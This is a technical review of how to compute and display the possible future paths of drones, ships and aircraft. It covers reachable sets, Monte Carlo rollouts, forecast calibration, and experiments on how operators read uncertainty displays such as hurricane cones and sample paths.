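One way to avoid a large grid is to restrict the shape of the set, for example to an ellipsoid, so that the computer tracks only a few numbers instead of millions of points. According to *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018), the more scalable of these methods require linear or nearly linear dynamics.

Another option is to calculate each axis separately. A single grid for position and velocity in three dimensions needs a trillion points, but three separate grids, one for each axis, need only 30,000. The result is less accurate. For the drone with the 10-metre disc, if a computer treats forward and sideways motion separately and allows 5 m/s² in each, the disc becomes a square with corners 14 metres from the centre. The drone can't reach those corners because it can't accelerate fully in both directions at once. Overestimating the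 reachable area is safe for a collision warning, but a map of landing sites could include sites the drone can't reach.

A neural network can replace the grid. In DeepReach, a 2021 method, the network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. During training, the computer picks states at random, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Park and Tu (2026) pick the states differently. They simulate the vehicle using what the partly trained network estimates to be the best command and worst disturbance, add some random variation, and train on the states along those paths. On their test problems, this was about as safe as the best existing method and gave smaller errors in V, with a much simpler training procedure.

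Jang and Xiao point out that these networks can estimate V too high or too low, and that when V is too high, the network marks an unsafe state as safe. They also prove that a function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still overestimate safety. They therefore train their own network with a one-sided rule that penalises overestimates of safety while rewarding as large a safe area as possible. The network takes in only the obstacles close enough to matter within the horizon, so it can handle a new scene without retraining.

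Jang and Xiao tested their network on a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, starting flights from states that the network had marked as safe. In a large room, 0.025 per cent of the flights ended in a collision, compared with 13.2 per cent for a DeepReach network trained specially for that scene. With sparse obstacles, the rates were 0.004 per cent for the new network and 0.10 per cent for DeepReach. Among dense obstacles, the new network classified as safe only 79 per cent of the states that sampled manoeuvres had shown to be safe, so a display based on it would show many safe states as unsafe. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, so the evidence that the states marked "safe" are safe is the low collision rate in simulation.

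Most of these methods also assume that the computer knows the drone's state exactly. If the position could be off by 2 metres, the 12-metre disc for collision warnings has to grow to 14 metres. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes this uncertainty in the calculation and lets it grow or shrink as new measurements arrive. A vehicle with three uncertain state variables then needs nine variables, because the calculation must also track the size of each error and how the errors are related. The method limits the probability of a collision at each instant but not over the whole flight. If the risk were 1 per cent at each of 100 independent instants, the total risk would be 63 per cent. In practice the instants are closely linked, so the total would be lower.

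Old information about other traffic also makes the set of possible states larger. Cleaveland, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Enabled Fast Planning and Control in Dynamic Environments with Intermittent Information*, studied an underwater vehicle that could locate ships only when it surfaced. The ships sailed at 5 metres per second, give or take 0.05, so 100 seconds after the last report each could be up to 5 metres ahead of or behind its expected position. The full calculation was too slow to run during a mission, so they trained a neural network on its results beforehand.

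### Simulating the drone's own choices

All the methods so far find what the drone could do under some sequence of commands. To estimate what it will probably do under its own policy, a computer runs many rollouts with random inputs, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. For each rollout, the computer draws a starting state from the range consistent with the sensor readings and a sequence of gusts from a wind model. Some researchers use the share of rollouts that succeed to score the robot's confidence in itself, which a later section covers.

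A major advantage of rollouts over grids is that the number needed for a given accuracy depends on the probability of the outcome, not on the number of state variables. A drone modeled with twelve variables therefore needs no more rollouts than one modeled with two, although each rollout takes somewhat longer.

If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from N rollouts is √(p(1 − p)/N). In the earlier bridge example, the drone was lost in 26 of 200 rollouts, or 13 per cent, which gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be between 8 and 18 per cent, which is precise enough for most decisions about whether to call the drone back.

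Rare outcomes are much harder to estimate. If the drone is lost once in 1,000 flights, a batch of 200 rollouts will contain no losses about 82 per cent of the time. About 3,000 rollouts are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss, and about 100,000 to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the probability. If N rollouts produce no losses, the probability of a loss is below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. After 200 rollouts without a loss, the risk could still be 1.5 per cent, so a display that showed "0%" would be misleading. Engineers can save time by simulating strong gusts more often than they occur and giving those runs less weight, but this only helps if they already know which conditions are dangerous.

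When the policy is unknown, as with somebody else's drone, the computer has to infer it from past movement. One method in Sankaranarayanan's slides, *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems*, estimates how the aircraft is being steered and projects that forward to calculate the probability that it will enter an unsafe area. The test used 45 minutes of drone flight data from Colorado, with predictions four and six seconds ahead. A second method infers the vehicle's objective, such as reaching a goal while avoiding a mountain. Sankaranarayanan reports that this was more accurate over longer horizons, although the models of motion and of possible goals were simple.

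A computer can also spread probabilities over a map directly instead of running separate rollouts. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes software that does this for a drone near a no-fly zone. If the probability of entering the zone is low, the drone continues. If the forecast is too uncertain, the software uses some energy to take a GPS reading or an extra photograph and locate the drone more precisely. It raises an alert when it cannot rule out a violation and has no resources left to check.

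### Learning the dynamics from flight data

Every rollout needs a model of how the drone moves. Engineers traditionally write this model by hand, with equations for thrust, drag and battery drain. Some effects are hard to put into equations, such as turbulence close to a bridge column or an ageing battery that loses voltage under load, so engineers can instead train a neural network on flight records. Each training example consists of the drone's state, the command it received, and its state a tenth of a second later. The network learns to predict the later state from the earlier state and the command. For a rollout, the computer feeds each predicted state back into the network to get the next one.

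Small errors can build up quickly in this loop. Suppose the network overestimates the drone's gain in speed by 0.02 metres per second at each 0.1-second step. The predicted position is 0.4 metres out after two seconds and 40 metres out after 20 seconds. A policy that corrects its course would remove some of this error in the simulation, but the predicted battery use might then be wrong. A model that predicts the next tenth of a second well may therefore forecast 20 seconds badly, so engineers need to test it over the full period that the display will show.

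Learned models also tend to fail without warning in conditions that are missing from the training data. A network trained only on light winds will still produce a prediction for a storm. One common precaution is to train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. If the predictions differ widely, the display can show a wider range or no forecast. However, networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

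### Guaranteed bounds and sampled probabilities

A guaranteed bound requires limits on what can happen but no probabilities. The 12-metre disc holds for every wind that pushes at up to 1 m/s², however often each wind occurs. If a gust pushes at 2 m/s², the drone could end up 14 metres from the centre, and the display would not show that the guarantee had failed. Engineers can avoid this by assuming stronger gusts, but then the disc covers places where the drone will almost never go. Longer horizons also enlarge the disc. After ten seconds, ½at² is 250 metres even without wind. The drone's top speed would reduce this, but the disc would still cover most of the bridge and be of no use to an inspector.

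A sampled probability stays informative over longer horizons because it accounts for the drone normally flying sensibly. But it depends on the wind model and the copied policy, and an error in either affects every rollout. If the forecast wind is 8 metres per second and the real wind is 10, a million rollouts would give a very precise probability for the wrong wind speed. The simulation may also leave out a cause of failure, such as a loose propeller.

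Worst-case calculations and simulated rollouts can give very different results for the same situation without either being wrong. A worst-case calculation may find that the drone could hit a column within five seconds, while only one rollout in 10,000 ends that way. The worst case is the better basis for an automatic brake, which has to work even in unlikely conditions. An operator deciding whether to photograph another pier needs the probability of a collision, since some sequence of commands and gusts could cause one on almost any flight near a bridge.

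Hague and Wolek (2025) combine them in *Occlusion-Aware Ground Target Search by a UAV in an Urban Environment*, which considers a drone looking for a car among tall buildings. They calculate where the drone could be after a given number of steps and the probability of seeing the car from each of those places. Together these give an upper limit on the drone's chance of seeing the car at that step, whatever policy chooses its route.

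### Checking the probabilities

A forecast is *calibrated* if events occur as often as it predicts. To check this, an engineer groups past forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the predicted event occurred. Of 200 flights with a stated 10 per cent risk of landing below the battery reserve, about 20 should land below it. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 12 to 28. A count of 40 would show that the forecast understates the risk.

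A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose half of all flights take place in strong wind, where 25 per cent land below the reserve, and half in light wind, where 1 per cent do. A display that shows 13 per cent for every flight is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the operator decide which flights to stop. The *Brier score*, which is lower for better forecasts, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. The constant forecast scores 0.113, while one that gives 25 per cent in strong wind and 1 per cent in light wind scores 0.099. Engineers should also check forecasts for strong and light wind separately, because a forecast that is too low in one and too high in the other can look correct on average.

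Shih (2019), in *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, took the probabilities from observed frequencies. Eight people steered a simulated vehicle to avoid another one. Shih trained a model to predict their choices and drew nested regions around the places where the vehicle might go. The smallest region allowed for only the most likely steering commands, and the larger ones allowed for a wider range. The probability attached to each region was the share of recorded paths that stayed entirely inside it, from 75 per cent for the smallest to 100 per cent for the largest. These figures should hold for new drivers only if they steer like the original eight.

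Real drone flights can test some forecasts much better than others. Every completed flight shows whether the charge at landing fell within the predicted range, so a few hundred flights are enough to test a range that should be right 80 per cent of the time. Forecasts from the same flight do not count as separate tests, because a wrong wind estimate would affect all of them. Losses are far rarer, and operators who heed the warnings will bring back many of the drones that would otherwise have been lost. If a display shows a risk of loss of 1 in 1,000 per flight, a company that makes 500 flights a year would expect one loss every two years and could not tell within a decade whether the true risk was twice as high. It would have to rely on a simulator, whose wind model may itself be wrong.

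## How should possible futures be drawn so that operators read them correctly?

An operator can misread a forecast even when its numbers are right. The best-studied example is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws on its maps, which widens ahead of a storm to show where the storm's centre will probably go. Many people think the widening means the storm will grow. Operators could misread a widening shape on a drone display in a similar way.

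Designers mostly choose from six ways of drawing a prediction, and each leaves the viewer something to work out.

| Form | What it shows | What it hides | What the viewer must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with time marks | One path, and the drone's place on it after each second | Every other path the drone might take | How far the drone may stray from the line |
| Widening cone | An area that holds the drone's position with some fixed probability | Where in the area the drone is most likely to be | What the edge means, and how much risk lies beyond it |
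| Nested contours | Areas of higher and lower probability at a given time | The separate paths that lead there | The chance of hitting a particular object |
| Bundle of sample paths | A selection of complete flights | The flights that the computer did not draw | Probability, from how closely the lines crowd together |
| Animated single outcomes | One possible result after another | Every result except the one on the screen | Probability, by counting or from memory |
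| Bar or dot chart | The spread of a result that has no location, such as charge at landing | Where and when the drone uses the charge | How many of the outcomes fall below a limit |

A line with time marks is the easiest to read. If the drone is flying at 5 metres per second, marks for each second are 5 metres apart, and they get closer together where it will slow down. The cockpit lines described earlier work much like this. The forecast usually gets worse with time, but a single line looks equally certain along its whole length. The other forms are meant to show this uncertainty.

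### One forecast drawn three ways

Suppose a drone is flying at 5 metres per second along a wall 2.4 metres to its right. In each rollout, the wind gives it a constant random acceleration. The components along and across its course are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². For simplicity, the drone is a point, and its autopilot does not correct the drift within two seconds.

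A constant acceleration a moves the drone ½at² in t seconds. After two seconds, its possible positions therefore centre on a point 10 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in each direction. The drone touches the wall if it drifts at least 2.4 metres to the right, which happens in 11.5 per cent of rollouts.

If the forecast is drawn as a cone containing the middle two-thirds of the sideways positions, the cone extends half a metre to each side after one second and just under 2 metres after two. At two seconds, the wall is about half a metre outside the cone, so an operator could easily conclude that the drone will miss it.

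Drawn as *contours*, the drone's possible positions after two seconds form a set of circles. The circle that contains the drone with probability p has a radius of

r = σ√(−2 ln(1 − p))

where σ is the standard deviation, here 2 metres. The 50 per cent circle has a radius of 2.35 metres and stops just short of the wall. The 80 per cent circle has a radius of 3.6 metres and crosses it. An operator who sees the wall between these two lines might put the chance of a collision at somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent. This is far too high, because most of the flights that end outside the inner circle end to the left, too far ahead or too far back.

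If the computer draws the forecast as 20 randomly chosen *sample paths*, an average of 2.3 will run into the wall. About 9 per cent of such drawings will show no paths hitting the wall, and about 7 per cent will show five or more. The same forecast could therefore look harmless or suggest a risk of one in four. The computer can avoid this by spacing the 20 paths evenly through the distribution of sideways drift, so that exactly two always hit the wall. But the operator may still think that a lamp on the wall is in more danger if one of the paths happens to end at it.

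### What people think a cone means

Experiments with hurricane forecasts have measured some of these mistakes. Forecasters base the width of the hurricane cone on their errors over the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside it about two-thirds of the time. The cone does not show the storm's size.

In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed 179 University of Utah students forecasts of two past hurricanes. Some students saw a cone and others saw a bundle of sample paths. A red dot marked an oil rig, and the students had to assume the storm would hit it. One group chose the storm's size on arrival from a row of nine circles, and another chose its wind speed from nine gauges. Neither drawing gave any reason to expect a change in size or wind speed.

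At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone increased the storm's size by about 0.7 of a step and its wind speed by almost 0.9 of a step more than those who saw the paths. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39 per cent of the path group. Only 39 per cent of the cone group and 53 per cent of the path group recognised that it showed the forecasters becoming less certain.

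Minor changes to the cone do not seem to help much. Padilla and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Ruginski and others that tested a standard cone, a cone without a centre line, and one with colour that varied with probability. With all three, people expected more damage at the later of two points on the storm's route, whereas with sample paths they expected less damage there.

A drone operator might think that a wide cone means a more dangerous flight, when it only means a less certain forecast. For example, the cone would widen if the drone lost its GPS signal, even in still air and far from any obstacle.

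A cone's edge causes a different problem, which psychologists call the *containment effect*. People treat places just inside a boundary as much more likely to be affected than places just outside it. In *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, Witt and Clegg (2021) compared a cone with 18 small squares that flew across the map along possible storm tracks in about a seventh of a second. Twelve of the squares stayed within the area the cone would have covered. Participants then decided whether to evacuate a town.

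For towns well inside that area, they chose evacuation about 95 per cent of the time with either display. For towns outside it, they did so 39 per cent of the time with the squares but 8 per cent with the cone, even though the cone's instructions explained that it contained only 67 per cent of the predicted paths. The analysis included just eight people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) similarly found that perceived risk dropped sharply at the edge of a cone and declined more gradually with animated paths.

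A higher evacuation rate does not prove that people understood the risk better. Witt and Clegg told participants that both a needless evacuation and an unprepared town would be costly, but gave no figures, so there was no correct rate. The moving squares also had a disadvantage in an earlier experiment with 40 students, which Witt, Clegg and colleagues report in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*. Participants evacuated towns near the centre of the forecast 94 per cent of the time with the cone but only 72 per cent with the squares. A drone operator who reacted the same way would worry more about a column off to one side and less about one straight ahead. The 2021 experiment did not find this drop at the centre, so the drop may depend on details of the task.

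The containment effect sometimes leads drone operators to read a boundary correctly. The drone cannot cross a guaranteed bound as long as the assumptions about wind and control hold, but it will end up outside a two-thirds probability boundary one time in three. The two shapes can look identical, and a display may need both. A designer could draw the guaranteed bound with a solid outline and show probabilities as shading that fades out gradually with no outline. The hurricane experiments suggest this would help, although they did not test the two together.

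### Forecasts with more than one likely path

A cone also assumes that the likely paths stay together. Witt and Clegg give two hurricanes as examples. In 2017, many of the forecast tracks for Hurricane Irma ran up either the east or west coast of Florida, but the cone did not show this split. In 2004, forecasters correctly expected Hurricane Jeanne to make a loop, so its cone became a circle that did not show which way the storm would go.

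Drones routinely do both of these things. A drone flying towards a bridge column might pass it on the left in half of its rollouts and on the right in the other half. The average of those paths goes straight into the column, so a cone with a centre line would show a collision that happens in none of the rollouts. The cone for a drone circling a tower would be a round patch, like Hurricane Jeanne's.

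Contours can show the two routes around the column as separate areas. One contour method for ships predicts each vessel's future position from either similar past voyages or Monte Carlo simulation. Both produce a *probability field*, which assigns a probability to each part of the sea. The software splits the forecast into as many time segments as the user chooses and draws one or more contours for each, to show where the ship is likely to be in that period.

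The two-second segments keep operators from mistaking crossing paths for a collision. Suppose two drones will cross the same point, one in three seconds and the other in nine. Contours covering the full ten seconds would overlap there and suggest a collision. With the segments, the operator can see that the drones will be there at different times. However, showing ten seconds for two drones this way requires ten sets of contours, which could clutter a small map.

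The designers of the ship display tried it on real cases, discussed it with users, and concluded that it could help people monitor traffic to prevent collisions and detect piracy or smuggling. They also applied it to pedestrians. Their work suggests that the display is useful for exploring a situation, but it is weak evidence that users read the probabilities correctly, because users can like a display and still misread it.

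### Sample paths and the pull of a single line

Sample paths can also show a split, and they have no outer edge that operators could mistake for a limit. The main danger is that people pay too much attention to individual lines. In another experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students a bundle of hurricane tracks with two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart, and asked which rig would suffer more damage. The rig closer to the centre of the forecast was always the better answer. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the closer rig lay on a line, but in 304 of 688 when the farther rig did.

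The researchers repeated the test with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage", to check whether the forced choice had caused the result. In the trials where students chose a rig, they picked the farther one in 238 of 420 when it was on a line, and in 1 of 481 when the closer rig was on a line. A drone operator could make the same mistake with the lamp on the wall.

Drawing more lines would leave fewer gaps but make individual lines hard to tell apart. The display could also redraw the bundle with new samples several times a second, so that no object stays on a line for long. This might reduce the influence of any one line on operators, but the flicker could distract them.

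Moving symbols have not shown a clear advantage over fixed lines. Witt and Clegg compared their 18 moving squares with 18 static lines in an experiment with 39 participants. Participants made similar evacuation decisions with both, so the earlier difference from the cone probably came from showing separate paths rather than from the movement. Witt and Clegg did not record whether a path crossed the town, so it is unclear whether moving symbols make people less influenced by individual paths.

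The colour of sample paths can show extra information. In a further experiment with 17 students, red squares stood for severe storms and orange squares for moderate ones. Participants were more likely to evacuate a town when the nearest square was red. A drone display could use red for paths that end in a collision or a flat battery, but the operator might then overestimate the probability of those outcomes because the red lines stand out.

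### Showing one outcome at a time

A display can show the samples one after another instead of all at once. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested this in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* with people recruited online, 96 for each type of display. Participants answered questions about the amount of a chemical in vials of seawater. One group saw *error bars*, which marked the range containing 95 per cent of the measurements. Another saw *violin plots*, shapes that are wider where values are more common. The third saw a *hypothetical outcome plot*, an animation that showed a new measurement every 0.4 seconds.

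In one question, people estimated how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. In one example, the correct answer was about 75 per cent, but over half of the people who saw error bars answered 50 percentage points too low, with most guessing 20 or 25 per cent. People who saw the animation gave much more accurate answers to questions that compared two or three quantities. For most questions about a single quantity, all three displays worked about equally well.

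Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) ran two further experiments that also included static bundles of lines, and they too report a benefit from animation (*Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*).

For drones, this suggests using animation mainly for comparisons. Suppose an operator can choose between two routes home. Depending on the wind, the drone could land with 5 to 25 per cent of its charge on either route, but in the same wind, the northern route always leaves it with one percentage point more. Two error bars would overlap almost completely and hide this difference. If each frame of an animation uses the same wind for both routes, the operator will see that the northern route leaves more charge in every frame.

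Animation takes time to watch, though. In ten seconds at 0.4 seconds per frame, an operator sees 25 outcomes. If the drone has a 2 per cent chance of being lost, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 25 will show a loss. With a two-second collision forecast, the operator would see only five outcomes before it was out of date. The moving squares in the hurricane experiments avoid this problem by showing all the paths together.

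### Results that have no location

Charge at landing is a number, so a map is a poor place to show its uncertainty. Suppose the rollouts give an average charge of 15 per cent at landing, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the drone must land with at least 10 per cent. A plain bar ending at 15 per cent would look safe because it clears the reserve line, although the drone lands below the reserve in about 16 per cent of rollouts.

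Adding an error bar to a bar chart shows the spread of possible values but can cause another mistake. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which people judged values inside the chart's bar to be more likely than values above its top, which is known as *within-the-bar bias*. If a bar starting at zero shows the predicted charge at landing, an operator could therefore overestimate the chance of landing with too little charge and call the drone back unnecessarily.

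A *quantile dot plot* uses dots instead of a filled bar. The computer divides the distribution into, say, 20 equally likely parts and draws one dot for each. In this example, three of the 20 dots fall below the reserve line, so the operator can count them and see that the risk is about three in 20. Unlike 20 random rollouts, the same forecast always produces the same plot.

A plot with 20 dots can't show rare outcomes reliably, because each dot represents a 5 per cent chance. If the battery has a 1 per cent chance of failing in mid-air, that outcome equals only a fifth of a dot and would not appear. The display would need to show it separately, for example as the text "1 in 100".

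### Can these results apply to drone operators?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and hardly any had experience with the forecasts they saw. Only 3 per cent of the Utah students in the cone experiment had been through a hurricane. They also never found out where the storm went, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

A drone operator sees thousands of forecasts and often learns within seconds whether one was right. Practice might therefore correct some misreadings, such as thinking that the drone can't leave a two-thirds cone. But an operator may have only a second or two to look at the display while also controlling the camera.

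Training may not prevent these mistakes, since Padilla and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues both cite evidence that even experts misread error bars. The experiments are therefore useful for choosing which mistakes to test for, but they don't reliably predict how often trained operators will make them.

### On a map or in the operator's view

A display can show a prediction on an overhead map or in the operator's view of the scene. An *augmented-reality* headset does the latter by drawing lines and symbols over the real surroundings, so the operator doesn't have to look away from the drone or work out which part of a map corresponds to the wall in front of them.

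Distances along the line of sight are hard to judge. Suppose a drone is 100 metres away and 30 metres above the operator's eyes. Its direction changes by about 2.7 degrees if it moves 5 metres sideways, but by less than 0.8 degrees if it moves 5 metres farther away at the same height. Seen from the operator's position, a predicted path towards a wall behind the drone would therefore look very short. On a map, both movements have the same length, but a map doesn't show whether the drone will pass over the wall.

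Some evidence for drawing the path in the scene comes from passengers. *Fly Away* (Meinhardt, Schramm et al., 2025) describes an earlier virtual-reality study of automated air taxis in which a path line on the windshield raised trust and perceived safety more than a tunnel or highlighted landmarks did. But operators, unlike passengers, have to decide when to intervene, so higher trust could be a bad result for them. In their own 40-person study, Meinhardt and colleagues found lower trust and understanding among those who sat in a moving chair, which suggests that simulators without motion may give overly favourable ratings.

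*SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested augmented reality with 15 amateur drone pilots, who inspected a building for defects in a virtual-reality simulator. An autopilot followed the planned route, but the pilots had to take over when the drone lost its GPS signal or met an obstacle. The paper also cites earlier work in which showing a drone's next movements in the scene improved efficiency and accuracy.

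Each pilot used three interfaces. One was an ordinary tablet display. The "full" augmented-reality version showed the camera picture, route and safety information at once. The "adaptive" version showed mainly the camera picture and route during normal flight, and switched to safety information when it detected a problem.

| Measure | Tablet | Full | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (higher is better) | 17.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
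| Access to safety information (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Defects marked | 83% | 79% | 72% |
| Average distance from the planned route | 2.84 m | 2.84 m | 2.62 m |

The adaptive version had the best average for situation awareness, while the full version had the best for access to safety information. In each case, only the leading version was significantly better than the tablet. The two augmented-reality versions did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show which is better. Some pilots liked having less clutter but felt insecure when the adaptive version hid information, which may explain the split. One pointed out that you have to trust the system to detect problems.

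The first three measures are the pilots' own ratings. Xu and colleagues chose not to freeze the simulation to ask factual questions, since this would have interrupted the task. The differences in defects marked and distance from the route could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the pilots flew or inspected better with augmented reality. The study also compared whole interfaces, so the effect of the predictions cannot be separated from that of the heading arrow or the floating camera picture.

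The most popular prediction was a line from the drone to its landing point that also showed the state of the battery. The line was normally green. As the charge ran low, a yellow section grew from the landing point towards the drone, and near the critical level a red section replaced it. Eleven of the 15 pilots praised the line, and one said it helped with planning the rest of the flight. It shows both a path and the state of the battery, which has no location of its own, but it gives a single estimate and does not show how uncertain that estimate is.

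The interface showed uncertainty about the drone's position separately, as a disc beneath the drone that became more transparent as uncertainty increased. Two professional pilots had found an earlier warning, a red cross, too distracting, and the designers wanted to keep the real drone visible. However, the disc becomes harder to see just when the operator has more reason to notice it. A dashed outline that widened with uncertainty but stayed equally visible might avoid this.

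Beyond 25 metres, the software enlarged the ring around the drone in proportion to the drone's distance from the pilot, so that the ring stayed visible. At 100 metres it was four times its normal size. This is fine for a ring that only helps the pilot find the drone, but a predicted area has to keep its true size. If the software made the 50 per cent circle from the wall example four times larger, its radius would grow from 2.35 metres to 9.4 and the circle would extend far beyond the wall.

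A real headset also has to draw the prediction in the right place. An error of 2 metres in the drone's measured position could make a path that runs 2.4 metres from a wall appear almost to touch it. Bright sunlight can make the drawing hard to see, a problem the virtual-reality test did not include.

The operator in the van cannot see the drone, so the predicted path would have to go on the camera picture. This would work for a column ahead of the drone, but if the wind is pushing the drone backwards, the column it is about to hit will be outside the picture, and the operator would need the map to see it.

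## Do operators steer better when they see where the vehicle could go?

Even a clear prediction is of little use if it doesn't change how the operator steers. Researchers have studied whether predictions change steering in ships, airliners, helicopters and remotely driven vehicles, mostly in simulators. Predictions should be most likely to help with ships, because ships respond so slowly.

### Predicting a ship's path

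Van Breda and Passenier (1998), in *Effect of Path Prediction on Navigational Performance*, asked channel pilots, the specialists who guide ships into port, to sail a simulated deep-draught vessel along an approach channel in difficult conditions. The pilots had basic radar and three path predictors. The most elaborate used a fast hydrodynamic model of the ship to draw its predicted path. A simpler one drew a curve using only the present speed and rate of turn, and the simplest drew a straight line from the present speed and course.

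The researchers measured how far the ship strayed from its planned route. Pilots kept to the route equally well with the simple curve and the exact model, and about twice as accurately with either as with the straight line.

Some arithmetic shows why the rate of turn matters so much. Suppose a ship is moving at 6 metres per second and turning at 0.2 degrees per second. A straight line from its present course ignores the turn, and the ship curves away from that line by roughly

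½vωt²

where v is the speed, ω is the rate of turn in radians per second and t is the time in seconds. The gap is 38 metres after one minute and about 150 metres after two. If the ship starts in the middle of a channel 200 metres wide, it will leave the channel in less than two minutes, while the line still points straight along it.

The rate of turn is also the earliest sign of what the ship is about to do. When the pilot moves the rudder, a turn builds up gradually, the turn changes the ship's course, and the new course carries the ship sideways. The curve bends as soon as the ship starts to turn, but the straight line swings round only as the course changes. The curve also helps the pilot end the turn in time, because a heavy ship keeps turning for a while after the rudder returns to the centre.

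The exact model also included changes in the turn that were still building up. This may have added little because a large ship's rate of turn changes slowly and the pilots knew what they had just done with the rudder. The comparison even favoured the exact model, since a simulator can predict its own ship perfectly. At sea, an unexpected current or an error in the ship's estimated loading would make the exact model less accurate.

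### Showing the room to manoeuvre

A predicted path can show that two ships will come too close, but the navigator also has to find a course or speed that prevents it. Ships' radar has long offered some help. An *automatic radar plotting aid* (ARPA) tracks nearby ships and calculates how close each will come. *Manoeuvring Simulation on the Bridge for Predicting Motion of Real Ships* describes the ARPA's "trial manoeuvre" mode, which shows how an encounter would develop if the navigator chose a different course or speed, but the navigator has to think of each alternative before testing it.

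A capability prediction shows the limits of all the possible manoeuvres at once. In *Capability Prediction* (2000), van Breda tested one with 12 people, who had to take a medium-sized ship across a traffic separation scheme, a busy area where ships going in opposite directions keep to separate lanes. A crossing ship meets traffic from one side and then from the other. Van Breda created critical encounters and compared an ordinary automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) with one that also showed the ship's predicted manoeuvring margins. Participants navigated significantly better with the margins, which van Breda attributes to better anticipation.

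A conference paper with the same main title, *Capability prediction*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The experiment tested two versions of the new display. One showed the boundary of the ship's possible movements and recommended the safest course. The other also accounted for changes in engine power and recommended a speed. Participants sailed under both normal and high workload, and the researchers judged them on safety and efficiency. They performed considerably better with the capability prediction.

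However, both versions recommended a course as well as showing limits. Participants could have ignored the boundary and followed the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much the boundary alone helped.

The conference paper's Dutch summary describes a series of simulator experiments on supervisory control of ships, which is closer to a drone supervisor's job. Steering was accurate only when people saw the predicted path and the predicted room to manoeuvre as well as the planned route. The planned route shows where the ship should go, but the supervisor also needs to see whether the ship is following it and still has room to do so.

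### Limits that change during a flight

Ice on the wings or a jammed control can shrink an aircraft's safe limits without the pilots noticing. In *On-Line Safe Flight Envelope Determination for Impaired Aircraft*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues cite a study in which loss of control in flight accounted for up to 23 per cent of fatal aircraft accidents between 2002 and 2011. Ordinary cockpit displays take many of their speed limits from stored tables, which assume the aircraft is undamaged and free of ice.

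The steepest safe bank shows how much ice can matter. In a level turn, the wings have to support the aircraft's weight and also pull it round, so an aircraft flying at speed V stalls if it banks beyond an angle φ given by

cos φ = (Vₛ/V)²

where Vₛ is its stalling speed with the wings level. At 170 knots, an aircraft that stalls at 140 can bank to about 47 degrees. If ice raises the stalling speed to 160 knots, the limit falls to 28 degrees, and a 35-degree bank that was safe before would now stall the aircraft.

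The researchers' software estimates the aircraft's aerodynamics from its sensors during flight. From this estimate, it calculates the speeds and climb angles at which the aircraft can fly steadily, then uses reachable sets to find the wider range of states the aircraft can enter and still recover from. The reachable-set step took about two seconds on a laptop.

In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues put the results on the primary flight display, the main instrument screen in front of each pilot. The display marked limits for airspeed, bank angle and vertical speed. On the vertical-speed scale, amber marked climbs in which the aircraft would lose speed even at full thrust, and descents in which it would gain speed even at idle. Red marked rates from which the aircraft could not return to steady flight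 within five seconds.

Twenty airline pilots, in ten crews of two, flew approaches to Memphis in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They averaged 14,700 hours of flying experience. Half used the conventional displays first, and half used the new ones first.

In the icing scenario, the aircraft's anti-ice system was working but couldn't clear the wings. With conventional displays, six of the ten crews went beyond the safe limits without knowing it. These limits included a safety buffer, so crossing them did not necessarily mean a stall. With the new displays, the crews kept significantly larger margins. The prediction also led them to extend the flaps at higher speeds, which lowered the stalling speed before they slowed down.

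The result was less clear in the other scenario. The aircraft's horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, was at an extreme angle that pushed the nose up. Pilots had to hold the nose down with the elevator, the smaller movable surface behind the stabiliser, which was already close to its limit. Air traffic control then told them to abandon the landing and climb. If they flew too fast or climbed too steeply, the elevator could reach its limit, and they would no longer be able to stop the nose from rising.

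With the new displays, six crews kept a larger elevator margin, three kept a smaller one, and one crew's margin barely changed. The average climb was shallower and safer. But crews also improved between their first and second runs, whichever displays they used first. They could also choose how much of the climb to leave to the automatic systems.

Only a few of the pilots understood why the speed limit was lower than usual. Others found it puzzling, and one crew thought it was a software fault. The researchers had not explained the scenario because they wanted to see whether the display was intuitive. An airline would train its crews, but a real fault may also come without an explanation. A note next to the limit, such as "stabiliser jammed", might have helped.

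The display also did not show some of the danger. The elevator sometimes reached its safety limit while speed and climb rate were still within theirs. Lombaerts and colleagues suggest this happened partly because they had calculated the speed and climb rate limits for steady flight, whereas an abandoned landing involves rapid changes.

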